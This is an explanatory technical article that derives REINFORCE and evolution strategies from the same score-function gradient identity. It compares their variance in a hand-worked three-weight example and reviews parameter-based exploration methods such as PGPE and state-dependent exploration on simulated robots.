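# REINFORCE and evolution strategies as one score-function estimator applied to actions and to parameters

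## The formula that both methods use

REINFORCE and evolution strategies both train a computer program by trial and error. They are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that high rewards become more common. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, a type of algorithm now used to train large language models. Evolution strategies come from a separate tradition of numerical optimisation, which borrowed the terms population, mutation and fitness from biology. Both methods add random variation, observe the reward, and move the program towards the variations that came with high reward. They differ in that REINFORCE varies the program's actions, while evolution strategies vary its parameters, the numbers inside the program.

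REINFORCE and evolution strategies both come from one formula, which computes a correlation. This makes them much more alike than a common account suggests, in which a gradient method determines why an action was good and corrects the network accordingly, while an evolutionary method only identifies which variants happened to do well.

### Policies, episodes and returns

A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. In the example from OpenAI's post *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), the policy plays the video game Pong. It takes in the pixels on the screen and computes the probability of moving the paddle up, moving it down, or doing neither. Such a policy is usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a list of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights.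 θ stands for this list and d for its length, which is about a million in the Pong example.

An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one game of Pong. It contains T actions, where T is called the horizon, and its total reward is the return, R. Because of chance, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs, so the goal of training is to maximize the expected return, E[R], which is the average of all possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a policy that wins (R = 1) three times in ten and otherwise loses (R = 0) has an expected return of 0.3.

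An obvious way to raise this number is to compute its gradient, the list of d derivatives that give how fast the expected return rises as each parameter increases, and take a small step in that direction. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the OpenAI post, describes two obstacles to getting these derivatives. First, if the actions are discrete and the policy always picks its top-rated one, a tiny change in θ either leaves every choice the same or flips one of them, and the return can jump. Second, the learner has no equations for the environment, such as a formula for how the score in Pong depends on the paddle.

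Randomness solves this problem because it makes the average return smooth. If the return depends on something random whose probabilities the learner controls, the average return changes smoothly with those probabilities, even where the return itself jumps.

### The identity, step by step

Let z be the random thing, and leave open for now what it is. Let p(z; φ) be its probability (or probability density), which depends on some adjustable numbers φ, and let R(z) be the return that follows from z. The expected return is

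E[R(z)] = ∫ R(z) p(z; φ) dz,

with a sum in place of the integral if z is discrete. The aim is the gradient of this with respect to φ, written ∇.

Start by moving the derivative inside the integral. R(z) does not depend on φ, because once z has happened the return is whatever it is. The derivative therefore falls on p alone:

∇E[R(z)] = ∫ R(z) ∇p(z; φ) dz.

The return has now escaped differentiation, and it stays that way to the end. But this integral is not yet an average that anyone could estimate by drawing samples, since the probability p has gone from it. So multiply and divide by p:

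∇E[R(z)] = ∫ R(z) [∇p(z; φ) / p(z; φ)] p(z; φ) dz.

The ratio in the brackets is a familiar object. By the chain rule, the derivative of log p is ∇p divided by p. Put that in, and the integral becomes an average over z again:

**∇E[R(z)] = E[R(z) ∇log p(z; φ)].**

This is the score-function identity. The factor ∇log p(z; φ) is the score of the sample z, and it gives the direction to move φ to make z more probable. The score-function estimator is the average, over a batch of samples, of each sample's return multiplied by its score. Its expected value equals the true gradient, though the estimate from any single batch will have some error.

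The formula is easy to check when there are only two actions. Suppose the agent takes action 1 with probability p and action 0 otherwise, and the returns are r₁ and r₀. The expected return is p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀, and its derivative with respect to p is r₁ − r₀. The score is 1/p for action 1 and −1/(1 − p) for action 0. The expected product of return and score is therefore p(r₁/p) − (1 − p)(r₀/(1 − p)), which also equals r₁ − r₀. The estimates average to the correct derivative even though the agent observes only one of the two returns on each trial.

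*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019), a survey of such estimators, sets out the conditions the derivation needs. The probability p must be a smooth function of φ, and swapping the derivative and integral must be valid. The survey gives an example where the formula fails. Let z be uniform between 0 and φ, with R(z) = z. The expected return is φ/2, so the true gradient is ½. The score is −1/φ for every sample, so the formula returns −½, which has the wrong sign. It fails because raising φ makes outcomes possible that previously had probability zero, and samples drawn at the current φ never include those outcomes. Gaussian noise avoids the problem because it gives every outcome some probability at every setting. So does a softmax, the function networks usually use to turn ratings of actions into probabilities.

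R does not have to be a smooth function of z. Mohamed and colleagues call the estimator general-purpose because it uses only the final value of R, so R can be a simulator, a discrete function or any other black box.

### Baselines, and the gradient as a covariance

If R(z) = 1 for every z, the left side of the identity is the gradient of a constant, which is zero, and the right side is the average score. So the score has mean zero.

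It follows that subtracting a constant b from the return changes nothing on average:

E[(R(z) − b) ∇log p] = E[R(z) ∇log p] − b · 0.

The number b is a baseline, and R − b is the advantage. The only restriction is that b must not depend on the sample whose return it adjusts. Subtracting a baseline leaves the estimator's expectation unchanged but can greatly reduce its variance. If every return lies between 100 and 101, for example, then without a baseline every sample produces a large update that makes it more likely to recur, and these updates cancel only after averaging over many samples. With b = 100.5, the updates are small, and they make samples with returns above 100.5 more likely and those with returns below it less likely. Williams named REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992), where he discusses using a running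 average of past rewards as the baseline. His theorem holds for any baseline, so it gives no reason to prefer one, but he considered the experimental evidence clear that an adaptive baseline can greatly speed up learning.

The zero mean has another consequence. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since the average score is zero, the subtracted term disappears:

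∇E[R(z)] = Cov(R(z), ∇log p(z; φ)).

The gradient of expected return is the covariance between the return and the score. Gradient ascent increases an entry of φ if the samples that a higher value of that entry would make more probable tended to have high returns. This holds whatever z represents.

### Noise in the actions: REINFORCE

Now let z be the actions a₁, …, a_T in an episode and the observations s₁, …, s_T that led to them. The adjustable numbers φ are the policy's weights θ. After observing sₜ, the policy gives action aₜ probability π(aₜ; sₜ, θ).

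The probability of the whole episode is a long product. It contains the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so their gradient is zero and they drop out, which leaves

∇log p = Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ; sₜ, θ).

The rules of Pong have left the calculation, and the learner never needed to know them. With a learning rate α, which sets the size of the step, the update after one episode is

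**θ ← θ + α (R − b) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ; sₜ, θ).**

This is REINFORCE, which Williams named as an acronym for the three factors: a nonnegative factor (α), the "offset reinforcement" (R − b) and the "characteristic eligibility" (the score). He proved that with a single learning rate for all weights, the average update is α times the gradient of expected reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, Lambert describes the same product as a number for how good the outcome was, multiplied by the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. For a language model, the action can be one token (a word or piece of a word), though many implementations treat the whole answer as a single action.

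When rewards arrive during the episode, the learner can delete every term that pairs an action with an earlier reward. An action cannot affect a reward that came before it, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) uses the zero-mean property to show that these terms average to zero. With an outcome reward, a single number at the end, no terms can be deleted, so every action in the episode gets the same multiplier, whether it was good or bad. Williams wrote that the method works by "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times", and he was not surprised to find it especially slow.

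### Noise in the parameters: evolution strategies

The identity also applies when z is a complete set of weights for the policy. The agent draws these weights from a Gaussian centred on θ, keeps them for a whole episode, and may then choose its actions deterministically. The draw is z = θ + σε, where ε is a list of d independent standard normal numbers and σ, the perturbation scale, sets how far the weights typically fall from θ. The adjustable numbers φ are the centre of the Gaussian, θ.

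The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus ‖z − θ‖²/(2σ²), where ‖z − θ‖² is the squared distance from the centre. Its gradient with respect to θ is (z − θ)/σ². Since z − θ = σε, the score is simply ε/σ. The identity then reads

∇E[R(θ + σε)] = E[R(θ + σε) ε] / σ,

and with N perturbed copies of the weights, the population, the update is

**θ ← θ + α · (1/(Nσ)) Σᵢ Rᵢ εᵢ.**

A baseline works here as it did before. Salimans and colleagues note that subtracting the return of the unperturbed weights turns each term into (R(θ + σε) − R(θ)) ε/σ, a finite-difference estimate of the slope along a random direction. Their implementation also evaluates perturbations in mirrored pairs, ε and −ε, and replaces the returns with their ranks within the population. Ranking keeps a single outlier from dominating the update, but the average step no longer exactly follows the gradient of average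 return.

OpenAI's post reasonably describes evolution strategies as REINFORCE with an agent whose "action" is to emit an entire parameter vector, chosen by a Gaussian policy. Williams had already derived the score (y − μ)/σ² in 1992 for a network unit whose output y is normally distributed around an adjustable mean μ. This is the evolution-strategies score for a policy with one parameter. damek's *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL* extends the idea to any optimisation problem, which becomes a reinforcement learning problem without observations once a distribution proposes candidate solutions and their rewards are used to adjust the distribution.

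Here are the two algorithms line by line, with N episodes to an update in both.

| Step | REINFORCE | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Add noise | Sample every action from π | Draw εᵢ once per episode and use the weights θ + σεᵢ |
| Run | N episodes, all with weights θ | N episodes, each with its own weights |
| Observe | Returns R₁, …, R_N | Returns R₁, …, R_N |
| Subtract a baseline | Rᵢ − b | Rᵢ − b |
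| Compute the score | Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ; sₜ, θ), by backpropagation | εᵢ/σ, known from the draw |
| Update | θ ← θ + α × average of (Rᵢ − b) × score | θ ← θ + α × average of (Rᵢ − b) × score |

### Two smoothed objectives

OpenAI's post calls the objective of the two methods identical, namely the expected reward. That is a little too quick, because the two expectations run over different noise. REINFORCE climbs

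J_actions(θ) = E[R], averaged over the actions that π with weights θ would sample,

and evolution strategies climb

J_parameters(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)], averaged over ε.

Each is a smoothed version of the jagged function that gives a noise-free policy's return. Salimans and colleagues compare the second to a Gaussian blur. The two are different functions of θ and need not peak at the same θ.

*The Policy of Truth* (Recht, 2018) points out that optimising over a family of distributions can reach the best non-random solution only if the family includes distributions that put all their weight on one option. This condition affects the two methods differently. A softmax policy can come arbitrarily close to always choosing the same action, so REINFORCE can reduce its sampling noise almost to zero during training. In evolution strategies, a Gaussian with fixed σ never narrows, so J_parameters remains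 an average over a neighbourhood of θ however long training goes on.

The plain estimator works poorly if σ shrinks during training. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) shows that when the same kind of gradient also adjusts σ, typical updates grow in proportion to 1/σ, so the search overshoots as it approaches an optimum. Salimans and colleagues saw no benefit from adapting σ and kept it fixed.

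### What neither method differentiates

The common account described at the beginning still appears in research papers. Martínez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write in *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* that policy-gradient and related methods "assume that the environment is smooth and differentiable with respect to actions", so that gradients can pass back through the trajectory by the chain rule. They propose evolution strategies for environments that don't meet this assumption. Later, they derive the evolution-strategies update from the score function, by the same steps that give REINFORCE.

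Their description does fit another family, which Mohamed and colleagues call pathwise estimators. These differentiate the return itself, so the return must have derivatives. REINFORCE does not need these derivatives and is not a pathwise estimator. If a person watched each episode and typed in the return, instead of the game of Pong computing it, both columns of the table would stay the same.

REINFORCE differentiates the policy's log-probability of an action. The derivative gives the change in weights that would make the action more likely, but only R, a number from outside the policy, carries information on whether the action was any good. Suppose the Pong policy makes a foolish move and wins the point anyway. REINFORCE raises the probability of the foolish move, and evolution strategies shift θ towards the weights that produced it. Neither method can detect the luck from that episode alone.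 Only further sampling, in which foolish moves mostly go with lost points, corrects the error.

According to Williams, REINFORCE in essence measures how changes in each unit's behaviour correlate with the changes in overall performance that follow. He contrasted it with backpropagation, which applies the chain rule through a network layer by layer and so exploits known chains of cause and effect. The two can be combined in a network with randomness only at its output, where backpropagation handles everything before the sampled action and correlation handles everything after it. This gives REINFORCE an advantage over evolution strategies, which use no knowledge of the network's wiring. Backpropagation only helps assign credit to weights once an action has been sampled, however, and gives no insight into why the reward came.

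### Where the two came from

The score-function estimator predates both uses. Mohamed and colleagues trace it to several groups in the 1960s, including Miller in 1967, who was designing stable nuclear reactors, and Rubinstein in 1969. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) adds a 1968 paper by Aleksandrov, Sysoyev and Shemeneva. Williars brought the estimator to neural networks in reports from 1986 onwards and then in the 1992 article. Evolution strategies began separately, with Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in the 1960s and 1970s, and used no gradient. Each round evaluated a batch of candidates, kept the best and mutated them to make the next batch. Wierstra and colleagues objected that such procedures, though successful, had no clear derivation from first principles. Their natural evolution strategies, which first appeared in 2008 and were published in full in a journal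 in 2014, replaced the surviving population with a probability distribution and moved it along the gradient of expected fitness. "Natural" refers to a rescaling of that gradient. For a Gaussian with the same fixed standard deviation σ in every direction, the rescaling only multiplies the gradient by σ², which can be absorbed into the learning rate.

Salimans and colleagues place their 2017 algorithm in this family. They also list other names for the same Gaussian estimator, including "parameter-exploring policy gradients", which makes the link to policy gradients explicit. The distinction between the two methods has since become even less clear. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026), on controlling robots from camera images, describes its method as evolutionary strategies applied in action space.

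In what follows, "evolution strategies" (ES) means the kind that estimates a gradient. Every perturbed set of weights contributes to the update according to its return, including those with low returns. The algorithm then discards all N sets and draws new ones around the new θ. In its post, OpenAI advises readers to forget the biology and think of ES as black-box optimisation with random sampling. Methods that keep the best candidate and breed from it are different algorithms, and a result about ES does not automatically hold for them.

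## One decision with three weights, worked by hand

A problem with one action and three weights is enough to show where the two methods differ. The policy multiplies each of three inputs by its own weight and adds the results, so the action is a single number, a = θ·x. The agent observes x = (3, 4, 0), all three weights start at zero, and the return is R = −(a − 1)². The best action is therefore 1, but the agent can learn this only from the returns of the actions it tries.

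At θ = 0 the action is 0 and the return is −1, which will serve as the baseline. The true gradient, for comparison, is 2x = (6, 8, 0), because raising the action from 0 increases the return at a rate of 2, and changing a weight moves the action in proportion to that weight's input.

### One sample, two estimates

ES perturbs the weights. Let σ = 0.1 and the draw be ε = (1, 0.5, −2). The perturbed weights are (0.1, 0.05, −0.2), and the action is 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.05 + 0 × (−0.2) = 0.5. The return is −0.25, which is 0.75 above the baseline. The ES estimate of the gradient is this advantage times ε/σ, or 0.75 × (10, 5, −20) = (7.5, 3.75, −15).

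For a fair comparison, REINFORCE's actions should vary as much as those under ES. The ES weight noise shifts the action by σ(3ε₁ + 4ε₂), which is normally distributed with standard deviation σ‖x‖ = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. REINFORCE therefore draws its action from a normal distribution centred on θ·x with standard deviation 0.5. We call this "matched noise" below.

The score of this action with respect to the mean is 0.5/0.5² = 2. REINFORCE turns this into a score for the weights by multiplying it by the policy Jacobian, the derivatives of the policy's output with respect to its parameters. For this policy the Jacobian is the input x, so the score is (6, 8, 0). Multiplying by the advantage gives 0.75 × (6, 8, 0) = (4.5, 6, 0).

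| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| True gradient | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| REINFORCE estimate | 4.5 | 6 | 0 |
| ES estimate | 7.5 | 3.75 | −15 |

The REINFORCE estimate has the right direction but is a quarter too short. The ES estimate is largest for the third weight, where the true gradient is zero. That weight's input was 0, so its value could not have affected the action or the return. But the weight happened to be negative, at −0.2, on a trial that went well, so ES pushes it further down.

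REINFORCE avoids this mistake because it uses the Jacobian, which has a zero in the third place, information that the return doesn't contain. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019) study the same kind of one-step problem in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* and point out that the learner can compute the Jacobian without interacting with the environment, since it designed the policy. In their bounds for this problem, searching over parameters takes more samples as the number of weights grows, but searching over actions does not.

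ES also has errors in the first two weights. Subtracting the REINFORCE estimate from the ES estimate leaves (3, −2.25, −15), whose dot product with the inputs is 9 − 9 + 0 = 0. The difference between the two estimates therefore comes entirely from noise that cancelled out before it reached the action. Hübotter, Thill and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Educated Guess* that the same happens in any layer of a network, where weight noise orthogonal to the layer's inputs uses up part of the perturbation without changing its output.

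### The action's score is an average of parameter scores

Suppose ES repeats this trial many times and we keep only the draws that produce the action 0.5. Among these, ε₃ still averages zero, because it doesn't affect the action. The other two must satisfy 3ε₁ + 4ε₂ = 5, and their averages are 0.6 and 0.8. The advantage is 0.75 every time, so the average ES estimate is 7.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.5, 6, 0), the same as the REINFORCE estimate.

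The same is true in general. Let the weights have some distribution centred on θ, and let the action have the distribution that results from it. Write S_par for the score of the sampled weights and S_act for the score of the action, both with respect to θ. The claim is that

**S_act(a) = E[S_par | a],**

where the right side is the average of S_par over all draws of the weights that lead to the action a.

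To prove it, take any function f of the action. The score-function identity gives the gradient of E[f(a)] in two ways, depending on whether the weights or the action count as the random sample:

∇E[f(a)] = E[f(a) S_par] and ∇E[f(a)] = E[f(a) S_act].

Subtracting one from the other gives E[f(a)(S_par − S_act)] = 0 for every f. If f is 1 when the action falls in some narrow range and 0 otherwise, the two scores have the same average over the samples in that range. Since S_act depends only on the action, it is the average of S_par given the action.

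This is Fisher's identity, which *Maximum likelihood estimation of regularisation parameters in high-dimensional inverse problems* (2019) calls a standard result in probability. Statisticians usually state it for a model with a hidden variable, here the weights, and an observed one, here the action.

The weights affect the return only through the action, so the advantage is a constant factor among draws with the same action and return. The REINFORCE estimate is therefore the average of all the ES estimates that share its action and return.

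Now apply the law of total variance, which splits the variance of any quantity X into two parts:

Var(X) = Var(E[X | Y]) + E[Var(X | Y)].

Let X be the ES estimate and Y the action together with its return. (For a list of numbers, Var means the sum of their variances.) The first term on the right is then the variance of the REINFORCE estimate. The second is the average spread among ES estimates that share an action and a return, and it can't be negative. **With matched noise, REINFORCE never has more variance than ES.**

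Statisticians call this kind of averaging Rao-Blackwellisation. *Rao-Blackwellized Stochastic Gradients for Discrete Distributions* (2018) uses it to improve other gradient estimators. The closest published result is a theorem in *Marginal Policy Gradients*, by Eisenach, Yang and colleagues (2018), about agents whose environment uses only part of each sampled action. In the video game *King of Glory*, the agent samples a two-dimensional vector to move a character, but the game uses only the vector's direction. The theorem shows that the score of the part used gives the same expected gradient as the score of the full action, with less variance. In a simple navigation task, the variance fell by about half. The theorem also covers ES if we treat the weight vector as the sampled action and the policy as the step that discards information. Eisenach and colleagues warn that the conditioning argument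 needs care for arbitrary distributions, but it holds for Gaussian weights and a linear policy.

Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, had already used the idea to train neural networks with random weights. (Salimans was later first author of the 2017 paper on evolution strategies.) In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, sampling the weights takes a million random numbers for each example. The weights affect the output only through the 1,000 sums that the units compute, so they sampled the sums directly. Theirs is a pathwise estimator, but the variance argument is the same. Sampling weights adds a positive term to the variance because many different weight draws give the same sum.

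### The variance in numbers

Both variances in the three-weight example have exact values. Let u = (3ε₁ + 4ε₂)/5 be the part of the noise that lies along the input. It is a standard normal number, and the action is a = 0.5u. The advantage is then

1 − (0.5u − 1)² = u − 0.25u².

The REINFORCE estimate always lies along x, and its signed length is the advantage times u/σ:

10u(u − 0.25u²) = 10u² − 2.5u³.

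For a standard normal number, u² averages 1, u⁴ averages 3, u⁶ averages 15, and odd powers average zero. The mean length is therefore 10, which correctly matches the length of (6, 8, 0). The mean square is 100 × 3 + 6.25 × 15 = 393.75. Subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 293.75.

ES has the same variance along the input, plus some in each of the d − 1 directions perpendicular to it. In any of these, the estimate is 10v(u − 0.25u²), where v is another standard normal number, independent of u. Its mean is zero, and its variance is 100 × (1 + 3/16) = 118.75. The total is

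**293.75 + 118.75(d − 1).**

To see how this grows, add weights with zero inputs, so that the input still has length 5.

| Number of weights, d | REINFORCE | ES | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 293.75 | 531.25 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 293.75 | 118,925 | 405 |

Averaging N independent samples divides the variance by N. Each entry in the table is therefore also the number of samples needed to bring the typical error down to 1, a tenth of the true gradient's length of 10. REINFORCE needs about 294 samples regardless of the number of weights, while ES needs about 531 with three weights and almost 119,000 with a thousand.

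These numbers agree with published results. Hübotter and colleagues show that for small Gaussian perturbations and one sample, the expected squared error is d + 1 times the squared length of the gradient, which would be 400 for three weights and 100,100 for a thousand. The example gives somewhat more because at σ = 0.1 the curvature of the reward adds to the noise. Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, compared noise on the weights with noise on the outputs, using REINFORCE for the latter. They found that averaging away the noise in the weight-based updates takes about as many samples as there are weights. Low-rank perturbations need fewer random numbers, but *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) finds that keeping the total error constant still requires a number of samples that grows at least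 in proportion to d.

### When the extra variance matters

Total error can be a misleading guide to how fast a policy improves. With a learning rate of 0.02, one step using the REINFORCE estimate from the example moves the weights to (0.09, 0.12, 0), and one step using the ES estimate moves them to (0.15, 0.075, −0.3). Both new policies choose the action 0.75 on the input (3, 4, 0), because the two estimates differ only by noise that doesn't affect the action for this input. If the agent never observes any other input, ES learns exactly as fast as REINFORCE, however many useless weights the policy has.

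The ES update had no basis for changing the third weight, and that change harms the policy on other inputs. If the agent next observes (0, 0, 5), the REINFORCE policy still chooses 0, but the ES policy chooses −1.5.

This explains an apparent conflict between two studies. Werfel and colleagues drew a new random input at every step, so every weight eventually affected the error. The best learning speed with weight noise was then lower than with output noise by a factor equal to the number of inputs. In *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation*, Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer (2022) trained linear networks on one fixed sequence of inputs that used only some of the input directions. Weight noise made all the weights fluctuate, including those whose inputs were always zero, but learning converged at the same speed as with output noise because the fluctuations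 in the unused weights never affected the error.

A learner can also perturb the weights and still assign credit as REINFORCE does. Züge and colleagues proposed a hybrid that adds noise to the weights, measures how far each unit's summed input moved, and multiplies that shift by the inputs. With the right scaling, the hybrid turns the ES draw in the example into (4.5, 6, 0). Hübotter and colleagues tested it on image classifiers, where it did far better than ordinary weight perturbation. So some of the disadvantage of ES comes from ignoring how the noise changed each unit's summed input, and a learner can correct this while still adding the noise to the weights.

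### Equal on average as σ shrinks

The result above holds for any σ, provided the noise is matched. A second result doesn't require matching but holds only as σ becomes small. In this case, both methods use the same policy, which samples its actions at random. REINFORCE uses that sampling as its noise, while ES adds noise to the weights and the policy still samples its actions.

Let J(θ) be the expected return of this policy, averaged over its actions. The expected REINFORCE update is ∇J(θ), leaving out the learning rate. ES climbs the average of J over the perturbed weights, and if J is smooth, the gradient can move inside the average:

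∇E[J(θ + σε)] = E[∇J(θ + σε)].

The left side is the expected ES update. On the right, ∇J(θ + σε) is the expected REINFORCE update at the perturbed weights. The expected ES update is therefore the average of the expected REINFORCE updates at points scattered around θ. If ∇J is continuous and does not grow too fast far from θ, this average tends to ∇J(θ) as σ goes to zero. **In this limit, the two methods have the same expected update but different variances.** *Variance Reduction for Evolutionary Strategies via Structured Control Variates* (Tang, Choromanski and Kucukelbir, 2020) derives both sides of this equation and combines the two estimators into one with less variance.

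With the squared reward, the two expected updates are equal for every σ because ∇J is linear in the weights. With the steeper reward R = −(a − 1)⁴, they differ, but the ES update approaches the REINFORCE update as σ goes to 0. If the policy samples its action around θ·x with standard deviation 0.5, the expected REINFORCE update at θ = 0 is (21, 28, 0). The expected ES update is (30, 40, 0) for σ = 0.1 and (21.09, 28.12, 0) for σ = 0.01.

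### Limits of the two results

In practice the perturbation scale σ is never zero, and making it tiny makes the ES estimate very noisy. The randomness of the policy's own actions acts as noise in the return for ES. If this noise has standard deviation 0.5, it adds 0.25/σ² to the variance of the estimate for each weight, which is 25 for σ = 0.1 and 2,500 for σ = 0.01. So as σ shrinks, the average direction of ES approaches that of REINFORCE, but its variance grows without limit. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) derives the best compromise between noise in the return, which favours a large σ, and curvature, which favours a small one. The best σ grows only as the square root of the noise's standard deviation, so even much noisier returns justify only a modest increase.

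How small σ must be also depends on the number of weights, d. A perturbation that changes each weight only slightly can still move the policy far from θ, because its typical length is σ√d. With σ = 0.1, that length is 0.17 for three weights and 100 for a million. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) shows that as d grows, σ√d must go to zero to guarantee that ES behaves as if the return were a linear function of the weights.

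Much work on ES also uses deterministic policies, as Tang and colleagues note. REINFORCE can't train such a policy directly, because a deterministic action has no score. There is then no REINFORCE update to compare with ES at small σ, and if the actions are discrete, the small-σ limit of the ES update may be useless. Suppose the agent gets a return of 1 when θ·x exceeds 0.2 and 0 otherwise. At θ = 0 the true gradient is zero, since a tiny change in the weights doesn't change the return. With σ = 0.1, some perturbations cross the threshold, and the expected ES update is about (2.2, 2.9, 0), which is a useful direction. With σ = 0.01, the expected update is almost zero.

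The variance result covers deterministic policies like the one in the three-weight example, but it requires REINFORCE to sample actions from exactly the distribution that the weight noise would produce. For a deep network, this distribution usually has no simple formula, so REINFORCE samples from a more convenient distribution and the result no longer strictly applies.

Matching also fails when an episode has more than one action, because the same perturbed weights shift all the actions together. In that case, the proof compares ES with an unusual version of REINFORCE whose action noise is correlated over the whole episode, so it does not rank ES against ordinary REINFORCE, which draws fresh noise at each step.

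## Walking robots and Atari games: noise once per episode or at every step

In an episode with many actions, REINFORCE draws new noise for every action, while ES draws noise only once. This difference doesn't appear in the one-action example. Researchers in Munich and Lugano studied its consequences on simulated robots between 2008 and 2010, and OpenAI used those consequences as a main argument for ES in 2017.

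Suppose a robot drives across a floor and turns at each of 100 steps by a random angle with a standard deviation of 1 degree. If it draws a new angle at every step, the turns mostly cancel, and it typically ends up about 10 degrees off its original heading. If it draws one angle from the same distribution and repeats it at every step, its heading typically changes by about 100 degrees, which takes it to a different part of the floor.

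Fresh noise at every step also makes a robot shake, and the rapid, contradictory motor commands can damage it (Rückstieß, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010, *Exploring Parameter Space in Reinforcement Learning*).

Fresh noise at every step also makes success hard to learn from. In *State-Dependent Exploration for Policy Gradient Methods*, Rückstieß, Felder and Schmidhuber (2008) imagine a robot that drives straight by default and has to leave a labyrinth within a set time. The noise may occasionally get it out, but the successful run contains many unrelated deviations, and the single reward at the end doesn't show which ones helped. A deviation that lasts for the whole episode is a different rule, such as "if there is a wall ahead, veer a little left". If the robot gets out, the learner can credit that rule.

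Later work has settled on the names action-based exploration, for REINFORCE and its relatives, and parameter-based exploration, for methods that add noise to the weights. *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (2025) uses both names this way.

### Parameter-exploring policy gradients

Sehnke, Osendorfer and colleagues (2008), in *Policy Gradients with Parameter-Based Exploration for Control*, proposed a method usually abbreviated to PGPE. It keeps a normal distribution for each weight of the controller, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. Before each episode the learner draws every weight θᵢ from its distribution. The controller then runs deterministically to the end, and the learner updates both numbers:

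μᵢ ← μᵢ + α (R − b)(θᵢ − μᵢ)

σᵢ ← σᵢ + α (R − b) [(θᵢ − μᵢ)² − σᵢ²] / σᵢ

The rule for the means is the ES update, except that each step also contains a factor of σᵢ². The rule for σᵢ widens the search when a draw more than one standard deviation from the mean did better than the baseline, and narrows it when such a draw did worse. PGPE is therefore ES with an adjustable perturbation scale for every weight. (Sehnke and colleagues also compare PGPE with "evolution strategies", but by this they mean the older kind that selects survivors.)

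They tested PGPE on three simulated tasks, averaging 40 runs of each method. In pole balancing, a linear controller with four inputs moves a cart to keep a pole upright in the centre of a track. PGPE learned fastest and reached the best result. In the FlexCube task, a cube with eight point masses at its corners, joined by springs, has to "walk" as far as possible. PGPE clearly beat REINFORCE in both learning speed and final reward. In the third task, a model of the biped robot Johnnie has to stay standing while random forces push it. REINFORCE learned faster at first, but PGPE overtook it after about 500 episodes.

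In Rückstieß and colleagues' version of the standing experiment, PGPE found a robust posture in fewer than 1,000 episodes, and REINFORCE needed twice as many. They note in their review that the task should have suited REINFORCE, because the controller has 1,111 weights and only 11 outputs.

These comparisons change several things at once, including the estimator and the treatment of σ. Another pole-balancing test changed only the timing of the noise. REINFORCE drew a new perturbation at each step with probability 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125, and otherwise kept the old one. It learned faster when it drew less often, although lowering the probability from 0.25 to 0.125 made almost no difference. Sehnke and colleagues explain that fewer draws reduce the variance but also restrict the range of behaviour the agent tries. Drawing the weights once per episode doesn't have this drawback, since one draw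 can change the response to every input.

On the same task, a policy-gradient method with action noise first learned to balance the pole and then, after a long plateau, to drive to the centre, while the methods with parameter noise learned both at once. Rückstieß and colleagues concede that learning one skill at a time could be an advantage on other problems.

The inventors of the methods produced all this evidence, using small controllers in simulation. *Parameter-exploring policy gradients* (Sehnke, Osendorfer and colleagues, 2010) reports that PGPE gained most from drawing its weights in symmetric pairs around the mean. This refinement carried over to much larger networks in OpenAI's ES.

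### State-dependent exploration

Rückstieß and colleagues wanted consistent noise without giving up REINFORCE. Their state-dependent exploration (SDE) leaves the weights of the policy alone and adds a second function to its output:

a = f(x; θ) + g(x; σε).

Here f is the policy, x is the current input and g is a function whose weights σε are random. The agent draws ε once per episode, so the offset varies between states but stays the same each time the agent returns to a given state.

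If f and g are both linear, this is the same as perturbing the policy's weights:

a = θ·x + σε·x = (θ + σε)·x.

An observer who recorded only the inputs and actions could not tell whether the agent had used SDE or ES. But the two differ for a network with hidden layers, because g adds its offset after the network has computed its output. This can produce an action that no setting of the weights would, such as a value above 1 from a network whose outputs cannot exceed 1.

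In the linear case, SDE uses the same noise as ES but assigns credit with the REINFORCE score, so the two methods' updates still differ. With the input and the draw from the three-weight example, SDE's gradient estimate is (4.5, 6, 0), the same as REINFORCE's.

In their simplest experiment, Rückstieß and colleagues had an agent move a point along a line towards zero, with a penalty equal to the squared distance from zero. They varied the number of actions per episode and counted how many episodes the policy needed to reach a fixed standard.

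| Actions per episode | Fresh noise at each step | State-dependent noise | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,450 | 3,350 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 9,150 | 1,850 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 9,700 | 1,050 | 9.2 |
| 45 | 8,800 | 650 | 13.5 |
| 60 | 8,050 | 500 | 16.1 |

Longer episodes hardly helped the agent with fresh noise, since the extra data came with extra variance. The agent with SDE improved steadily.

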